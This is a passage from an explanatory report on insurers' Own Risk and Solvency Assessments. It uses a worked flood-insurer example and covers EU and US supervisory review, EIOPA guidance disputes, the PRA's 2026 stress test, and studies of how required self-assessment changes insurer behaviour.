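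The decision also affects the firm's products. If the firm insures 40,000 homes along the river, the reinsurance costs €200 a year for each home. The firm could raise all their premiums by the same amount, but customers on higher ground would be the most likely to leave, and the firm would keep the homes most likely to flood. It would do better to charge according to each home's exposure or to make customers bear more of the loss from a small flood. The directors should have the actuarial function's advice on this, since the directive requires that function to give an opinion on both underwriting policy and reinsurance.

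The firm then has to enforce the growth limit. The broker it relies on probably earns commission on each policy, and so has an incentive to keep selling. If a firm relies on systems and controls to reduce its risks, EIOPA expects it to consider whether they would work under stress. A cap on the number of homes in each postcode, built into the quoting system, is harder for the broker to evade than an emailed request to slow down.

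In September, a competitor offers to transfer some of its home insurance policies along the same river. The risk team estimates that the policies would raise the underwriting need from 160 to 170, and recalculates the last ORSA. Leaving aside the price and any profit on the policies, cover would be 121% now and 119% in the third year. The recalculation takes an afternoon, and the directors learn before they negotiate that the policies would use up the margin they have just paid for. The transfer might also require a new ORSA, because EIOPA gives portfolio transfers as an example of a significant change in a firm's risk profile.

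A board that looked only at the SCR would have seen cover of 150% now and 135% after three years of growth at 10%, and would have had no reason to slow down. The reinsurance would have looked like a waste of money, because even if it reduced the standard formula's underwriting figure by the same proportion as it reduced the firm's own estimate, it would raise SCR cover in the third year only from 135% to 138%. The directors would probably have approved the original plan and declined the reinsurance.

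Suppose a flood in the third year costs this faster-growing firm 100. Its own funds fall from 360 to 260, and it breaches its SCR of 266. Under the plan the board chose, the firm insures fewer homes, so the same flood costs it about 85. If the reinsurance pays 30 of that, own funds fall from 322 to 267, well above an SCR of at most 225.

If there is no flood, the board that looked only at the SCR ends the three years with a larger business and 38 more in own funds. Its decision would look like the better one in most three-year periods, so an outsider cannot judge from the results of a firm's decisions whether it used its ORSA well.

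### Signs that a firm used its assessment

An outsider can compare the dates of the assessment and the decision to check whether one could have informed the other. If the river insurer's board approved its growth plan in February and first saw the ORSA in March, the assessment could not have informed the approval unless the directors had seen earlier results. If the ORSA came first, the dates are weaker evidence, because directors can receive a paper and ignore it. The outsider should also check whether the paper on the growth plan contains the ORSA's figures for that plan, including the effect on cover in later years.

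A rejected or altered option is stronger evidence. The river insurer can produce a plan for 10% growth, the table showing why that plan failed, and a final plan for 4%. Managers could fake this by proposing 15% growth that nobody wanted and then settling for the 10% they had intended. The sales department's earlier budget would help expose this, because a department that expected to grow by 10% would have planned its hiring for that growth.

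CEIOPS suggests checking whether a model's results trigger action and help to set risk limits, and the same evidence is useful for an ORSA. At the river insurer, an outsider could look for:

- a signed reinsurance contract, dated after the assessment
- lower sales targets for the managers responsible for the river
- different quotes for two similar homes, one on the flood plain and one on a hill
- applications that the quoting system refused because a postcode had reached its cap

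These changes cost the firm money or reduce its sales, so it is unlikely to make them only to impress a supervisor, whereas revising a risk policy costs almost nothing. EIOPA expects the record of each ORSA to include the resulting action plans, the reasons for them and the proposed timing of any steps to improve the firm's finances. An outsider can then check what happened to each action in last year's record.

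The firm can also use a questionnaire, as CEIOPS proposes, to ask the people who receive a model's results how they could use them, how they actually do and why. Staff can easily claim to use the results, so their explanations are better evidence than ticked boxes. For example, an underwriter has probably read the flood results if she can describe a policy she refused because of them.

A shock tests whether the firm uses the assessment to run the business during the rest of the year. The river insurer's board had decided that any single loss above 30 would trigger a new assessment. Suppose a flood in October costs the firm 35 after reinsurance. Own funds fall from 292 to 257, and cover falls to 111%. With growth of 4%, cover would still be only about 110% in the third year, so the firm could not rely on future profits to restore it. Own funds would still be at least 128% of the SCR, and no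 capital rule would force the firm to act. The directors are using the assessment if they receive new figures within weeks and discuss the dividend. Waiting for the annual report in the spring would breach both the board's own trigger and the directive's requirement to reassess without delay.

### An assessment that changed nothing

The Dutch Association of Insurers says that the ORSA process must continuously trigger decisions and actions. This is a good aim for a firm, but it would be risky to judge firms by it. If supervisors counted actions, managers would act just to raise the count, and a firm that had already made sensible decisions would have to invent new ones.

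Suppose that a year later the river insurer has grown by 4%, as planned, and the reinsurer offers to renew the contract for 9. The new assessment puts cover close to the level the board expected, and the directors leave the plan unchanged. They are right to, because last year's decision already took account of the risk.

A working assessment can also prevent bad proposals from reaching the board. If managers know that directors will ask about flood exposure, they may drop or redesign a plan for a new riverside development before they write a paper. The minutes would then show that the board approved everything. An outsider could learn more by asking managers which plans they dropped and looking for early drafts.

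To tell whether an assessment that changed nothing was sound or just paperwork, an outsider should ask what result would have changed the decision. The river insurer can answer with two thresholds. With its other assumptions unchanged, cover would fall below 120% by the third year if growth exceeded about 5% a year or if the reinsurance price exceeded about 10.5 a year. If the directors recorded those thresholds when they approved the plan, they can check each year whether the firm has crossed one. For example, they would need to reconsider the plan if reinsurance renewed at a price of 12, but not at 9.

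The board's limit needs the same scrutiny. If the river insurer had reduced it from 120% to 100% in May, the original plan for 10% growth would have passed, with cover of 104% in the third year, and the assessment would have changed nothing. A board can have honest reasons to accept more risk, but it should record them and openly accept the consequences for policyholders. EIOPA lists major amendments to risk tolerance limits among the changes that may call for a new ORSA, so a firm that lowers its limit to fit its plan may have to repeat the assessment.

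## How supervisors judge an assessment that belongs to the firm

An insurer's supervisor sees more of the ORSA than any other outsider. It receives the results, can ask for the papers behind them and can question the directors. But firms can copy whatever a supervisor specifies. If the river insurer's supervisor told it to assume a correlation of 0.5 between its underwriting and market losses, the firm would probably comply, and the supervisor wouldn't find out what the firm's managers believed. If the supervisor instead accepted any correlation that came with a reason, another insurer could copy 0.25 from the standard formula, add a paragraph about diversification, and also pass.

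Supervisors can't fully escape this dilemma, but they can make it less severe by setting questions without dictating the answers and by checking the report against evidence the firm produced for another purpose.

### How a review proceeds

An EU supervisor reads the ORSA report as part of a wider review of the firm. *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (Zweimueller, 2018), an EIOPA presentation to Irish actuaries, lists the subjects on which a supervisor should form a view. The list starts with how the firm earns its money, where it stands against competitors and how fast it wants to grow. The supervisor then compares the firm's assumptions with those of the standard formula for each category of risk, and expects the firm to justify the differences.

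For the capital plan, the supervisor considers the forecasting assumptions, combinations of adverse events, the quality of the own funds and the contingency plans. It also asks whether the firm could raise capital or buy reinsurance under stress. In a group, it examines the size and credibility of the diversification benefits. It looks at whether the directors challenged the results and whether anyone acted on them promptly. In EIOPA's usage, the "ORSA outcome" includes the actions that follow the assessment, so reviewing the report alone is not enough.

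The business plan is an obvious document for supervisors to compare with the ORSA. If the river insurer's ORSA assumes growth of 4% and its sales budget assumes 10%, the firm cannot be following both. Board minutes show what the directors knew when they approved the budget.

Earlier forecasts are also useful, because the firm wrote them before it knew the result. The river insurer's plan for 4% growth with reinsurance projected own funds of €302 million and a solvency need of €240 million after one year, which is cover of 126%. Suppose the broker kept selling and the firm grew by 9%. If own funds came out as forecast, the need would be about €252 million and cover would be just under 120%, below the board's limit. The forecast may have been honest, but the supervisor should ask when the directors learned that the firm was growing at more than twice the planned rate, and what they did about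 it. A new report that started from the latest figures would not show that growth had exceeded the plan.

One missed forecast is weak evidence of bias. Over several years, though, luck should produce some errors in each direction, so an insurer whose profits always fall short of its projections probably has biased assumptions.

After reading the report, the supervisor can ask questions, meet the board, inspect the firm or tell it to fix a weakness in its risk management. Zweimueller says the ORSA may trigger further supervisory analysis, so a poor answer about office values could lead to a closer look at all the firm's investments. When a group operates in several countries, its supervisors coordinate through a college. XPRIMM's *EIOPA updates guidelines to facilitate information-sharing within supervisory colleges* (2026) reports that in April 2026 EIOPA revised its guidance on what these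 supervisors should share.

In the United States, the lead state reviews the group's Summary Report. Under the NAIC's model act, the commissioner uses procedures similar to those regulators already use to analyse and examine large insurers. The insurer must keep supporting documents and produce them on request or during an examination. An analyst can compare the report with the group's financial statements and with last year's report, and examiners can later check whether underwriters work under the limits the report describes. If the analyst has doubts, regulators can ask more questions or widen the examination.

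The American analyst starts with only a summary, so the review depends heavily on knowing what else to request. Asking for the result at three different correlations, for example, will show how much the correlation matters, which a clearer description of it would not.

In the United States, the NAIC created a feedback pilot project in 2012 so that regulators could give high-level comments on the reporting requirements before they took effect in January 2015, according to PropertyCasualty360. A trial run suits this kind of rule because firms risk little by submitting a frank draft, and regulators can see what firms produce before deciding how much to prescribe.

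### What EU supervisors found

EIOPA (2017) gathered the first experiences of 31 national supervisors, up to the end of 2016. Most insurers had made good progress with the assessment. They had written policies, involved the heads of their key functions and looked suitably far ahead. Small insurers had more trouble, particularly with the quality of their data.

Boards did much worse. Directors did not seem fully involved, so they did not challenge crucial parts of the assessment, including the choice of stress tests. Most insurers' strategic decisions did not reflect the ORSA's results. EIOPA wrote that this did not meet the relevant requirements, citing Article 45(4), the use requirement, and then invited insurers to improve. A supervisor would hardly have responded so gently if most insurers had breached their SCR. Patience was reasonable in the first year of a new regime, but the loose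 wording of the use requirement also gave supervisors little to enforce.

Many assessments also did not reflect the firm's own view of its risks. Some insurers relied automatically on the standard formula to estimate their overall solvency needs, and some reports left out the required analysis of whether the formula fitted the firm. In many cases, the list of risks was unrelated to the firm's business model. EIOPA encouraged firms to use their own categories of risk as well as the directive's. Some groups designed one process for all their subsidiaries, and the subsidiaries' reports then missed material local risks.

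Firms apparently found it easier to set up a process than to form an opinion and use it. Supervisors can also check a process more easily, by asking for the policy and the list of people involved, so firms had good reason to start there. These findings are rough, because EIOPA did not say how many insurers it meant by words such as "majority", and national supervisors may have judged directors' involvement by different standards. The review is also too old to show how boards behave now.

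By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 supervisors had given insurers individual feedback on their ORSAs and 20 had given public feedback to the whole market. Eighteen had done both, and six had done neither. A public letter reaches every insurer, but insurers can easily turn it into a checklist. A question to one board about why it reduced market risk from 80 to 70 is much harder for another firm to copy, but it takes far more of the supervisor's time.

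EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) reports significant progress in bringing climate risk into ORSAs since EIOPA issued an opinion on the matter in 2021, but also remaining problems with quality, effectiveness, consistency and comparability. Supervisors can fairly demand quality from a firm's own assessment. Comparability is harder to demand, because two insurers with different customers and different honest opinions about floods should produce different results. Yet a supervisor who cannot compare them will struggle to notice that one has left floods out. Article 45a prescribes two ranges of warming, which makes assessments somewhat more comparable but limits the firm's choice of scenario.

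### Capital add-ons and candour

Article 45(7) prevents a supervisor who agrees with the river insurer about its risks from simply making the firm's own figure the new requirement. To raise a single insurer's SCR, the supervisor has to show that the firm meets one of the conditions for a capital add-on in Article 37. The main ones are:

- The firm's risk profile deviates significantly from the standard formula's assumptions. In addition, requiring an internal model must be inappropriate or have proved ineffective, or the firm must still be developing one.
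- The firm's risk profile deviates significantly from the assumptions of its internal model, and it has failed to adapt the model in a reasonable time.
- The firm's governance falls so far short of the directive's standards that it cannot properly identify, measure and manage its risks, and other measures are unlikely to correct this soon enough.

A further condition covers insurers whose risks do not match the assumptions behind relief such as the volatility adjustment.

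Before it bought reinsurance, the river insurer had own funds of 300, an SCR of 200 and a solvency need of 260, measured on the same basis as the SCR. The supervisor might require it to develop a partial internal model for flood risk and impose an add-on of 60 in the meantime. The SCR would rise to 260, and the firm's margin would fall from 100 to 40. A loss of 50 would then put the firm in breach of its SCR, whereas without the add-on it would still cover 125% of the requirement. The supervisor would have to review the add-on at least once a year.

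If the firm's capital need exceeded its SCR only because the board wanted 99.9% confidence, the supervisor would have no ground for an add-on, because the excess would come from caution rather than from a deviation between the firm's risk profile and the SCR's assumptions. Article 45(7) therefore protects a cautious board quite well, but it gives much less protection to a board that reports that those assumptions fit the firm badly.

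In 2017, EIOPA acknowledged that insurers might wonder whether reporting a major deviation would mean having to develop an internal model. It replied that the aim of the ORSA is to improve risk management. That is true, but it does not rule out such a requirement. Zweimueller's advice to firms, "Don't hide risks, but show how you manage", is more helpful to an insurer that can buy reinsurance at a fair price than to one with no affordable remedy.

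Supervisors can reduce the advantage insurers gain by not disclosing problems. EIOPA describes the standard formula as a model of a hypothetical average insurer and expects every real insurer to deviate from it at least slightly. Supervisors should therefore question an insurer that reports no deviation before one that reports a large deviation and explains it. If they spent their limited time on the firms that disclosed problems, other firms would learn to disclose less.

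A firm that withholds its own estimate also takes a legal risk. If the supervisor discovers that the risk team calculated 260 but the firm reported 205, the firm has a governance problem in addition to its flood exposure. A supervisor can strengthen the incentive to be frank by letting a candid firm try reinsurance or slower growth before facing a capital add-on, which is consistent with treating the add-on as a last resort. But the supervisor can't promise never to act on what the firm discloses. If the capital requirement is too low to protect customers, protecting them has to come before rewarding the firm's honesty.

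### Testing planned actions in a live exercise

A supervisor can read about a management action without learning whether it would work. In May 2026, the PRA ran the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test, a three-week simulation in which British general insurers had to respond to a crisis as it developed. KPMG (2026) describes a sequence of cyber disruption, natural catastrophes and a market downturn, during which firms had to answer the PRA's requests promptly. According to Actuarial Post's *DyGIST 2026*, the PRA wanted to assess insurers' solvency and liquidity, test how effective their risk management and management actions were, and prepare its own response to a market-wide crisis. The firms the PRA planned to invite write more than 80% of the premiums in the general insurance market it regulates.

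The PRA published the results of the exercise, which covered 25 major insurers, in November. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that the sector kept its required level of solvency, but that its resilience depended heavily on reinsurance and on support from wider corporate groups. Hughes (2026), in *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps*, adds that the regulator found weaknesses in cyber data. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, welcomed the results in a press release, *PRA’s Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026), and emphasised its market's resilience.

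The finding that firms depend on reinsurance and parent companies is probably the more useful one, because no single firm can test that dependence. Suppose the river insurer and nine similar firms each planned to raise 60 of new debt after the same flood. They would need 600 from investors who might have only 300 to lend. Each ORSA could look reasonable, and only someone who had read all ten could see that the plans were incompatible. The same problem can arise when many firms rely on one reinsurer, or when a parent has promised the same money to several subsidiaries.

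An earlier British stress test raised similar doubts. *UK life insurers pass BoE stress test*, a Risk.net article, reports that 16 life insurers withstood a severe market and longevity shock, but their surplus capital fell by 64% and there were questions about whether some of their management actions were plausible.

Even a live exercise only partly tests such actions. No reinsurer had to pay a real claim, and no parent had to transfer real money. The PRA confirmed in July 2025 that the exercise would begin the following May, so firms had ten months to prepare for a crisis that would normally come without notice. In one respect the simulation was harder than a real crisis, in which, KPMG points out, firms would have had market data and messages from trade bodies.

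Seers and Tinson (2026) report in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* that insurers complained of heavy reporting demands and asked the regulator to reconsider the format. Some reporting pressure is realistic, because a supervisor would want figures during a real catastrophe. But if a firm's best people spent the three weeks filling in templates, the exercise partly measured how well they report.

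The PRA also set the scenario, so an insurer whose greatest danger lay elsewhere could do well in it and still have a poor view of its own risks. A supervisor could better judge an individual ORSA by comparing the management actions in the firm's latest report with those its managers turned to in May, and checking how long each took to arrange and who had to agree. The public cannot make that comparison because the Bank of England chose to publish the findings only in aggregate.

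### The dispute over pandemic guidance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, EIOPA consulted on a statement about what supervisors should expect of ORSAs. Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, objected that the statement would turn firms' attention from their own risks to compliance. EIOPA had anticipated this complaint in its *Consultation on the Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19*, where it promised to balance respecting the ORSA as the firm's "own exercise" with making supervisors' expectations clear.

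The final text, EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), went some way to meet the objection. The draft had said that the pandemic should trigger an extra ORSA. The final version asks each insurer to keep assessing whether it needs one, and lists material changes in risk that might justify it, such as worse underwriting results in the affected lines of business. An insurer may limit the extra assessment to the parts of its risk profile that have changed. EIOPA kept a minimum horizon of three years for most insurers, however. It also named many subjects to consider:

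- disputes over what policies cover
- customers who cancel
- claims for business interruption, travel and cancelled events
- the role of state support
- restrictions on dividends

The river insurer shows why Insurance Europe had a point. A hurried risk team could go through the statement's examples of non-life claims, mark business interruption, travel, event cancellation and medical malpractice as irrelevant, and conclude that the pandemic hardly affected the firm. The firm's real problem might be that its office tenants were working from home and would not renew their leases. The statement mentions capital markets in general terms, but nothing in it would lead the team to the offices. A team that started with the firm's own balance sheet would quickly find the risk to its rental income.

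EIOPA's case is stronger for an insurer that would otherwise have done nothing. A list that mentions disputed coverage may prompt the insurer's lawyers to reread the policies, and under the statement firms need to consider each point only as far as it is relevant to them. Most of the list consists of questions, but the three-year horizon supplies an answer. A firm could still defend a shorter period if it was outside the "majority" for which EIOPA set that horizon.

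The timing suggests that the guidance mattered less than either side implied. EIOPA (2021) released the statement in July 2021 and said it expected most insurers to have already included a pandemic scenario in their ORSAs. An insurer that used its assessment to run the business would have reconsidered its position in spring 2020, so by then the guidance could mainly help supervisors deal with firms that had not done so.

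Insurers made the same argument about climate change guidance. Insurance Europe's *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA’s climate change ORSA guidance* (2022) warns that guidance can become a de facto standard, because supervisors may ask a firm to justify departing from it. Lowet reports that EIOPA's stakeholder group welcomed examples and good practices but wanted insurers to remain free to define their scenarios, and thought it essential to preserve the full meaning of the "O" in ORSA.

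A supervisor can ask for reasons without taking the assessment away from the firm. An insurer with its own view should have reasons ready, and explaining them may even improve the assessment. But if only the firms that depart from the example must justify themselves, following it becomes the easiest course, especially for a small insurer with one risk officer. A supervisor could remove much of that advantage by also asking the firms that followed the example why it suited them.

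### The proposal to cut the guidelines

In April 2026, EIOPA proposed cuts to the guidelines, aiming to make them at least 25% shorter where possible. It had already shortened nine other sets. According to Hadjistyllis, EIOPA would delete a guideline if the revised law already covers the point or if firms and supervisors already follow the practice.

The Actuarial Association of Europe accepted the first reason and disputed the second. It argued that if a practice depends on a guideline and the guideline is removed, new staff and leaders may not know why their predecessors followed the practice. The association also pointed out that guidelines can protect insurers. For example, one that EIOPA proposed to delete requires supervisors to raise serious concerns about an internal model before the firm has spent a great deal on it. The association had no comments on the ORSA guidelines themselves,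 so its argument about established practice is general.

Insurance Europe, which had resisted new guidance on the pandemic and the climate, was also cautious about deleting existing guidelines. It replied that deleting a guideline does not reduce the work if the legal duty and the supervisor's expectations stay the same. Small insurers and new entrants might have to work out for themselves what the deleted text had explained. On the ORSA, it asked EIOPA to keep the link with strategic decisions clear. Its two positions can be reconciled, because a new guideline costs insurers money to follow, whereas they have already paid to follow an old one and can cite its wording when a supervisor asks for more.

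Nobody has shown that practice would decline without the guidelines. EIOPA could look for evidence in the nine sets it shortened earlier, by checking whether supervisors in different countries have begun to interpret the rules differently. Anyone claiming that good practice is established for the ORSA also needs evidence newer than the 2017 review, which found that most boards were not using the results even with the guidelines in force. That finding weakens both sides' arguments, because good practice was not established then and the guidelines had not been enough to establish it.

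The consultation closed on 8 July 2026. A week later, EIOPA published the last instruments it had to produce under the revision of Solvency II, but XBRL International's *EIOPA completes Solvency II Review mandate* (2026) does not list the ORSA guidelines among them.

Deleting a guideline that repeats Article 45 would make little difference to a supervisor reviewing an ORSA, who can cite the article instead. Deleting the guidance on what a firm should record would matter far more, because that guidance is harder to replace. If the river insurer kept no record of its assumptions, the reasons for them and the directors' challenge, a supervisor could still read its conclusion that it needs 260, but would have trouble finding out whether anyone had argued about it.

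EIOPA has added sections on business model analysis, joint on-site inspections and early intervention to its guidelines on the supervisory review process (EIOPA, 2026). The revised guidelines apply from 30 January 2027. This is a promising way to divide the work between supervisor and insurer, because a supervisor who understands how an insurer makes its money can ask better questions about the ORSA without telling the firm what to write in it. It also demands more of supervisors, who will need enough time and skill to recognise a good answer that they did not prescribe.

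## Evidence on whether required self-assessment changes what firms do

An ORSA is worth the insurer's money and the supervisor's time only if it leads the firm to do something it would not otherwise have done. That is hard to observe. The river insurer might have bought flood reinsurance without an ORSA, perhaps because a competitor had just suffered a bad flood. To find out, a researcher needs similar insurers that did not have to carry out an ORSA, and the EU has hardly any. Solvency II introduced the ORSA for almost every insurer in January 2016, together with a new capital requirement and new disclosure rules.

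The United States allows a better comparison because the states adopted the NAIC's model act in different years and exempted smaller firms. There is little research, but two studies use these differences. Both find that insurers changed their behaviour, and one finds that the change was for the worse.

### The staggered start in the United States

*Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct* (Hills, Hribar and Krupa, 2025) uses the dates when states adopted the ORSA to study how often insurers broke state rules on claims, premiums and policy terms. Six states adopted it in 2013, 13 in 2014, 15 in 2015, five in 2016 and ten in 2017, when the NAIC made it a condition of its accreditation programme. The sample covers 139 listed American insurers between 2007 and 2019. The violations come from a database of penalties compiled by Good Jobs First, a research group, and range from a $30,000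 fine for miscalculating the value of salvage to an order that UnitedHealth refund $114.5 million to customers it had overcharged.

Hills and colleagues compared the change at insurers that had come under the law with the change over the same years at insurers that had not. If the share committing a violation in a typical year rose from 30% to 40% among covered insurers and from 20% to 23.5% among the others, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 6.5 percentage points. Those shares are invented, but 6.5 points is the effect the study found. The researchers compared each year's newly covered insurers only with firms that the law did not yet cover or never would, because insurers covered earlier might still have been adjusting to it, which would have made them a misleading baseline.

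Violations began to rise about two years after a state adopted the law and remained higher for more than five. Hills and colleagues think managers had previously overestimated the cost of breaking the rules. An insurer that delays claims keeps its customers' money invested for longer and may persuade some of them to settle for less, but it risks fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A manager who has never worked out those costs may stay well within the rules, and the ORSA makes the firm work them out. The study reproduces part of a risk report one insurer prepared for its ORSA in 2014, which rated regulatory risk as medium in likelihood and low in impact.

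Several other results fit this explanation. The likelihood of a violation rose by 11.3 percentage points at more complex insurers, which had more to learn from a firm-wide assessment, and by 10.7 points at insurers that had broken the rules before the law. The researchers found no effect at simpler insurers or those with clean records. They also found no effect on other offences, such as breaches of workplace safety rules, from which an insurer gains little.

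The same study found that covered insurers' share prices became less volatile, and that violations rose mainly at the firms whose volatility fell. Those firms seem to have become safer for investors while treating some customers worse. Both can happen together because paying claims late or in part strengthens an insurer's finances. An ORSA assesses whether a firm is able to pay its customers, and a firm can carry out that assessment honestly while looking for ways to pay them less.

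The main doubt is whether insurers broke more rules or regulators caught more of them. Hills and colleagues point out that only the lead state receives the ORSA Summary Report, yet the rise was statistically significant in the other states and not in the lead state. Two facts weaken this evidence against better detection. The two estimates did not differ significantly from each other, and the model act allows the lead state to share the report with other regulators. A stronger argument against better detection is that a high-level account of solvency would do little to help an examiner find a mishandled motor claim.

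Another limitation is that the study's exempt group includes all firms with premiums below $500 million, and the exempt firms had fewer violations than the larger firms even before the law. Comparing only insurers just above and just below the threshold would be a cleaner test, because a firm with $520 million of premiums probably resembles one with $480 million in most respects apart from the ORSA. But few listed insurers are that close to the threshold, and some might hold their premiums down to stay exempt.

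The researchers also applied the $500 million threshold to each listed company's total revenue, whereas the act has a separate $1 billion threshold for groups. A group with $700 million in revenue spread over several small insurers would be exempt from the act, but the study would count it as covered. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they are unlikely to have created the result.

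Krupa (2024), in *Do Enterprise Risk Assessments Affect Tax Aggressiveness*, used the ORSA's introduction to study how aggressively insurers avoided tax. Krupa found that insurers significantly reduced their aggressive tax positions once the law required a firm-wide assessment. Such positions carry risks that a tax department is poorly placed to judge, and Krupa concluded that managers had learned about risks they had underestimated.

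So insurers became more cautious about tax and less cautious about customers after the same duty took effect. The explanation that managers learned something fits a change in either direction, so it is hard to disprove. The two studies are also not fully independent. Krupa worked on both, and both depend on when states adopted the law, so any other change that followed the same timetable could distort both results.

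Even so, these findings are the best evidence that the ORSA affects what some firms do, since an insurer that had merely filed a report would have had no reason to change its tax planning or claims handling. They do not show that the ORSA improved the decisions it was designed for, such as how fast to grow or how much reinsurance to buy. Because the sample consists of listed companies, they also provide little evidence about mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders.

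The effect of the European rules is harder to isolate. *Regulatory Differences and Shadow Insurance* (2021) compares American insurers that belong to EU groups with domestic American insurers, and finds that the EU-owned insurers appeared to become financially stronger because of Solvency II. That could reflect the whole reform, including the SCR. The ORSA itself is probably not the cause, because the domestic insurers were coming under their own ORSA laws at around the same time.

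### What insurers report about themselves

Surveys let researchers reach mutual insurers and firms outside the United States and ask directly about decisions. The most detailed one is rather old. For *ORSA Process Implementation for Internal Stakeholders*, Bradley, Motiwalla and colleagues (2015) surveyed insurers in late 2014, when many American states had only just adopted the law and Solvency II did not yet apply. They received answers from 141 insurers, about 28% of those invited.

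More than 80% of the insurers said they used the ORSA at least to some extent in key strategic decisions. Yet 84% said it had little or no effect on how they allocated capital within the firm, and 67% said it had led to minor changes or none in how they assessed whether they had enough capital. These answers can both be true, because an insurer may use its ORSA to buy reinsurance without moving capital between business lines, and 64% said they had refined or were refining their methods of reducing risk. But the person in charge of the ORSA usually filled in the survey, and "to some extent" is a very easy answer for that person to give.

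The differences between regions are larger than the overall figures suggest:

| Share of insurers reporting | US and Canada | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant change in how they assess capital adequacy | 3% | 32% | 33% |
| No change in how they allocate capital internally | 66% | 18% | 33% |

Bradley and colleagues could not tell whether North American insurers already had good methods or had taken less interest in the exercise. The European figures are inconclusive because insurers there were preparing for all of Solvency II and may have credited the ORSA with changes that the new capital rules would have caused anyway. Half of the European insurers gave regulatory compliance as their main motive for the ORSA, and only 26% gave good risk management.

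Among all respondents, 11% said the new process had materially increased their estimate of the capital they needed, and 9% said it had materially reduced it. This is mildly reassuring about bias, because the second figure should have been much larger if insurers had mainly used the ORSA to justify holding less capital. However, a firm that had always understated its needs would appear in neither group.

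Later surveys are more favourable. Durán Santomil and Otero González (2020), in *Enterprise risk management and Solvency II*, surveyed chief risk officers at Spanish insurers and concluded that Solvency II had promoted firm-wide risk management and improved governance. Hausruckinger and Hanika (2026), in *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation*, report that 71.8% of respondents saw great value in the ORSA for risk culture and decisions. Milliman's *2024 ORSA barometer survey for insurers in Ireland* (2024) also found that insurers there valued the process. Neither the Spanish nor the Irish survey comes from a disinterested source, because chief risk officers gained status and staff from these rules and Milliman is a consultancy that advises insurers. Answers that named specific decisions, such as cancelling a product or reducing a dividend, would be stronger evidence than ratings.

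Hausruckinger and Hanika conclude that some insurers may treat the ORSA as a pure compliance exercise. They base this on the weaker survey results and on EIOPA's 2017 finding that insurers did not adequately use ORSA results in their decisions. They also mention progress on climate risk, where only a small minority of insurers had analysed scenarios in their ORSAs before EIOPA issued guidance. Insurers evidently change what goes into an ORSA when a supervisor asks for something specific, but this progress does not show whether any of them then insured fewer homes on flood plains.

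### Firms that chose to manage risk this way

A much larger body of research concerns enterprise risk management (ERM), in which a firm manages all its risks together rather than leaving each to a separate department. The ORSA obliges insurers to do something similar, so evidence on whether ERM works is relevant, but most firms in these studies adopted it voluntarily.

Hoyt and Liebenberg's *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011) is the best-known study of ERM among insurers. It covers listed American firms and identifies those with ERM by searching company filings and news reports. Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm relative to the value of its assets, was roughly 20% higher for insurers with ERM than for the others.

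Good management could produce such a gap by itself. Take 100 insurers, half of them well run with a Tobin's Q of 1.2 and half badly run with a Q of 1.0, and assume that ERM has no effect at all. If 40 of the well-run firms adopt it and only 10 of the badly run ones do, the averages are

adopters: (40 × 1.2 + 10 × 1.0) / 50 = 1.16

others: (10 × 1.2 + 40 × 1.0) / 50 = 1.04.

Insurers that adopt enterprise risk management (ERM) could look almost 12% more valuable even if ERM did nothing for them. Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for this by modelling each firm's decision to adopt ERM alongside its value. The correction is only as good as the model of that decision, and managers' competence is far harder to observe than a firm's size or debt.

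McShane, Nair and Rustambekov's *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (2011) used Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings to measure how good an insurer's ERM was, rather than just whether it had ERM. Firm value rose with the rating as insurers moved from weak risk management to sound management of individual risks, but it did not rise further for insurers that S&P credited with true ERM. This counts somewhat against the ORSA, whose distinctive contribution is supposed to be the view across all risks together. But shareholder value is a poor measure of success for a rule that protects policyholders, because a board that holds more capital as a result of its ORSA may make its customers safer and its shares slightly less attractive.

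Comparing the same insurers before and after they adopt ERM removes some of the difference in management quality. Eckles, Hoyt and Miller did this and found that insurers' risk fell after adoption, while their operating profit per unit of risk rose. Hills and colleagues similarly found lower share-price volatility after the ORSA became compulsory, and it is encouraging that the voluntary and required versions of the practice had consistent results. But an insurer may adopt ERM as part of a wider change, such as the arrival of a cautious chief executive, who may be the reason risk fell.

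European studies give similar results and have similar weaknesses. *The Effects of ERM Adoption on European Insurance Firms Performance and Risks* (2021) finds a premium for adopters in 24 years of data on listed insurers. For *The impact of ERM on insurer performance* (2023), Otero González, Durán Santomil and Hoyt built an index of 76 variables from the answers of chief risk officers at 44 Spanish insurers. Insurers with higher scores earned a better return on equity. Solvency II required risk management at all 44, so the study compares how thoroughly firms did it, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. However, a profitable insurer can afford a larger risk department, and its risk officer may also describe that department more generously.

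Share prices suggest that recognition by outsiders also matters. Eastman and Xu (2021), in *Market reactions to enterprise risk management adoption*, found that insurers' shares did worse than expected when firms adopted enterprise risk management (ERM) before 2005, the year S&P began to include it in its ratings, and better than expected when they adopted it later. The programmes may have improved over time, but investors may also have started to value ERM because it could now improve a firm's rating.

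An earlier version of the study, *Market Reactions to Enterprise Risk Management Adoption*, adds that investors rewarded insurers with ERM and penalised those without it on key dates after November 2011, as the ORSA law became more certain. Investors evidently expected the law to affect insurers' value, but not necessarily to make insurers safer. A firm without ERM faced the cost of setting it up, and would have been worth slightly less even if its new ERM department achieved nothing.

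### Insurers that failed

If self-assessment prevents failures, the effect should eventually appear in the record of insurers that got into trouble. For *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018), EIOPA asked national supervisors to name up to five causes for each of 180 cases between 1999 and 2016. The two most common were a lack of competence among managers or staff and poor governance and control, much as the Sharma report had found in 2002. Among the financial causes, technical provisions that were too low stood out, and supervisors considered them the key problem in 27 cases.

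An honest ORSA should reveal these weaknesses, so the cases support the reason for having one. But they don't show whether it works, because almost all of them occurred before insurers had to carry one out. EIOPA also had no matching sample of healthy insurers. Poor governance may be nearly as common among firms that survived, and supervisors are more likely to look for it and find it once a firm is in trouble.

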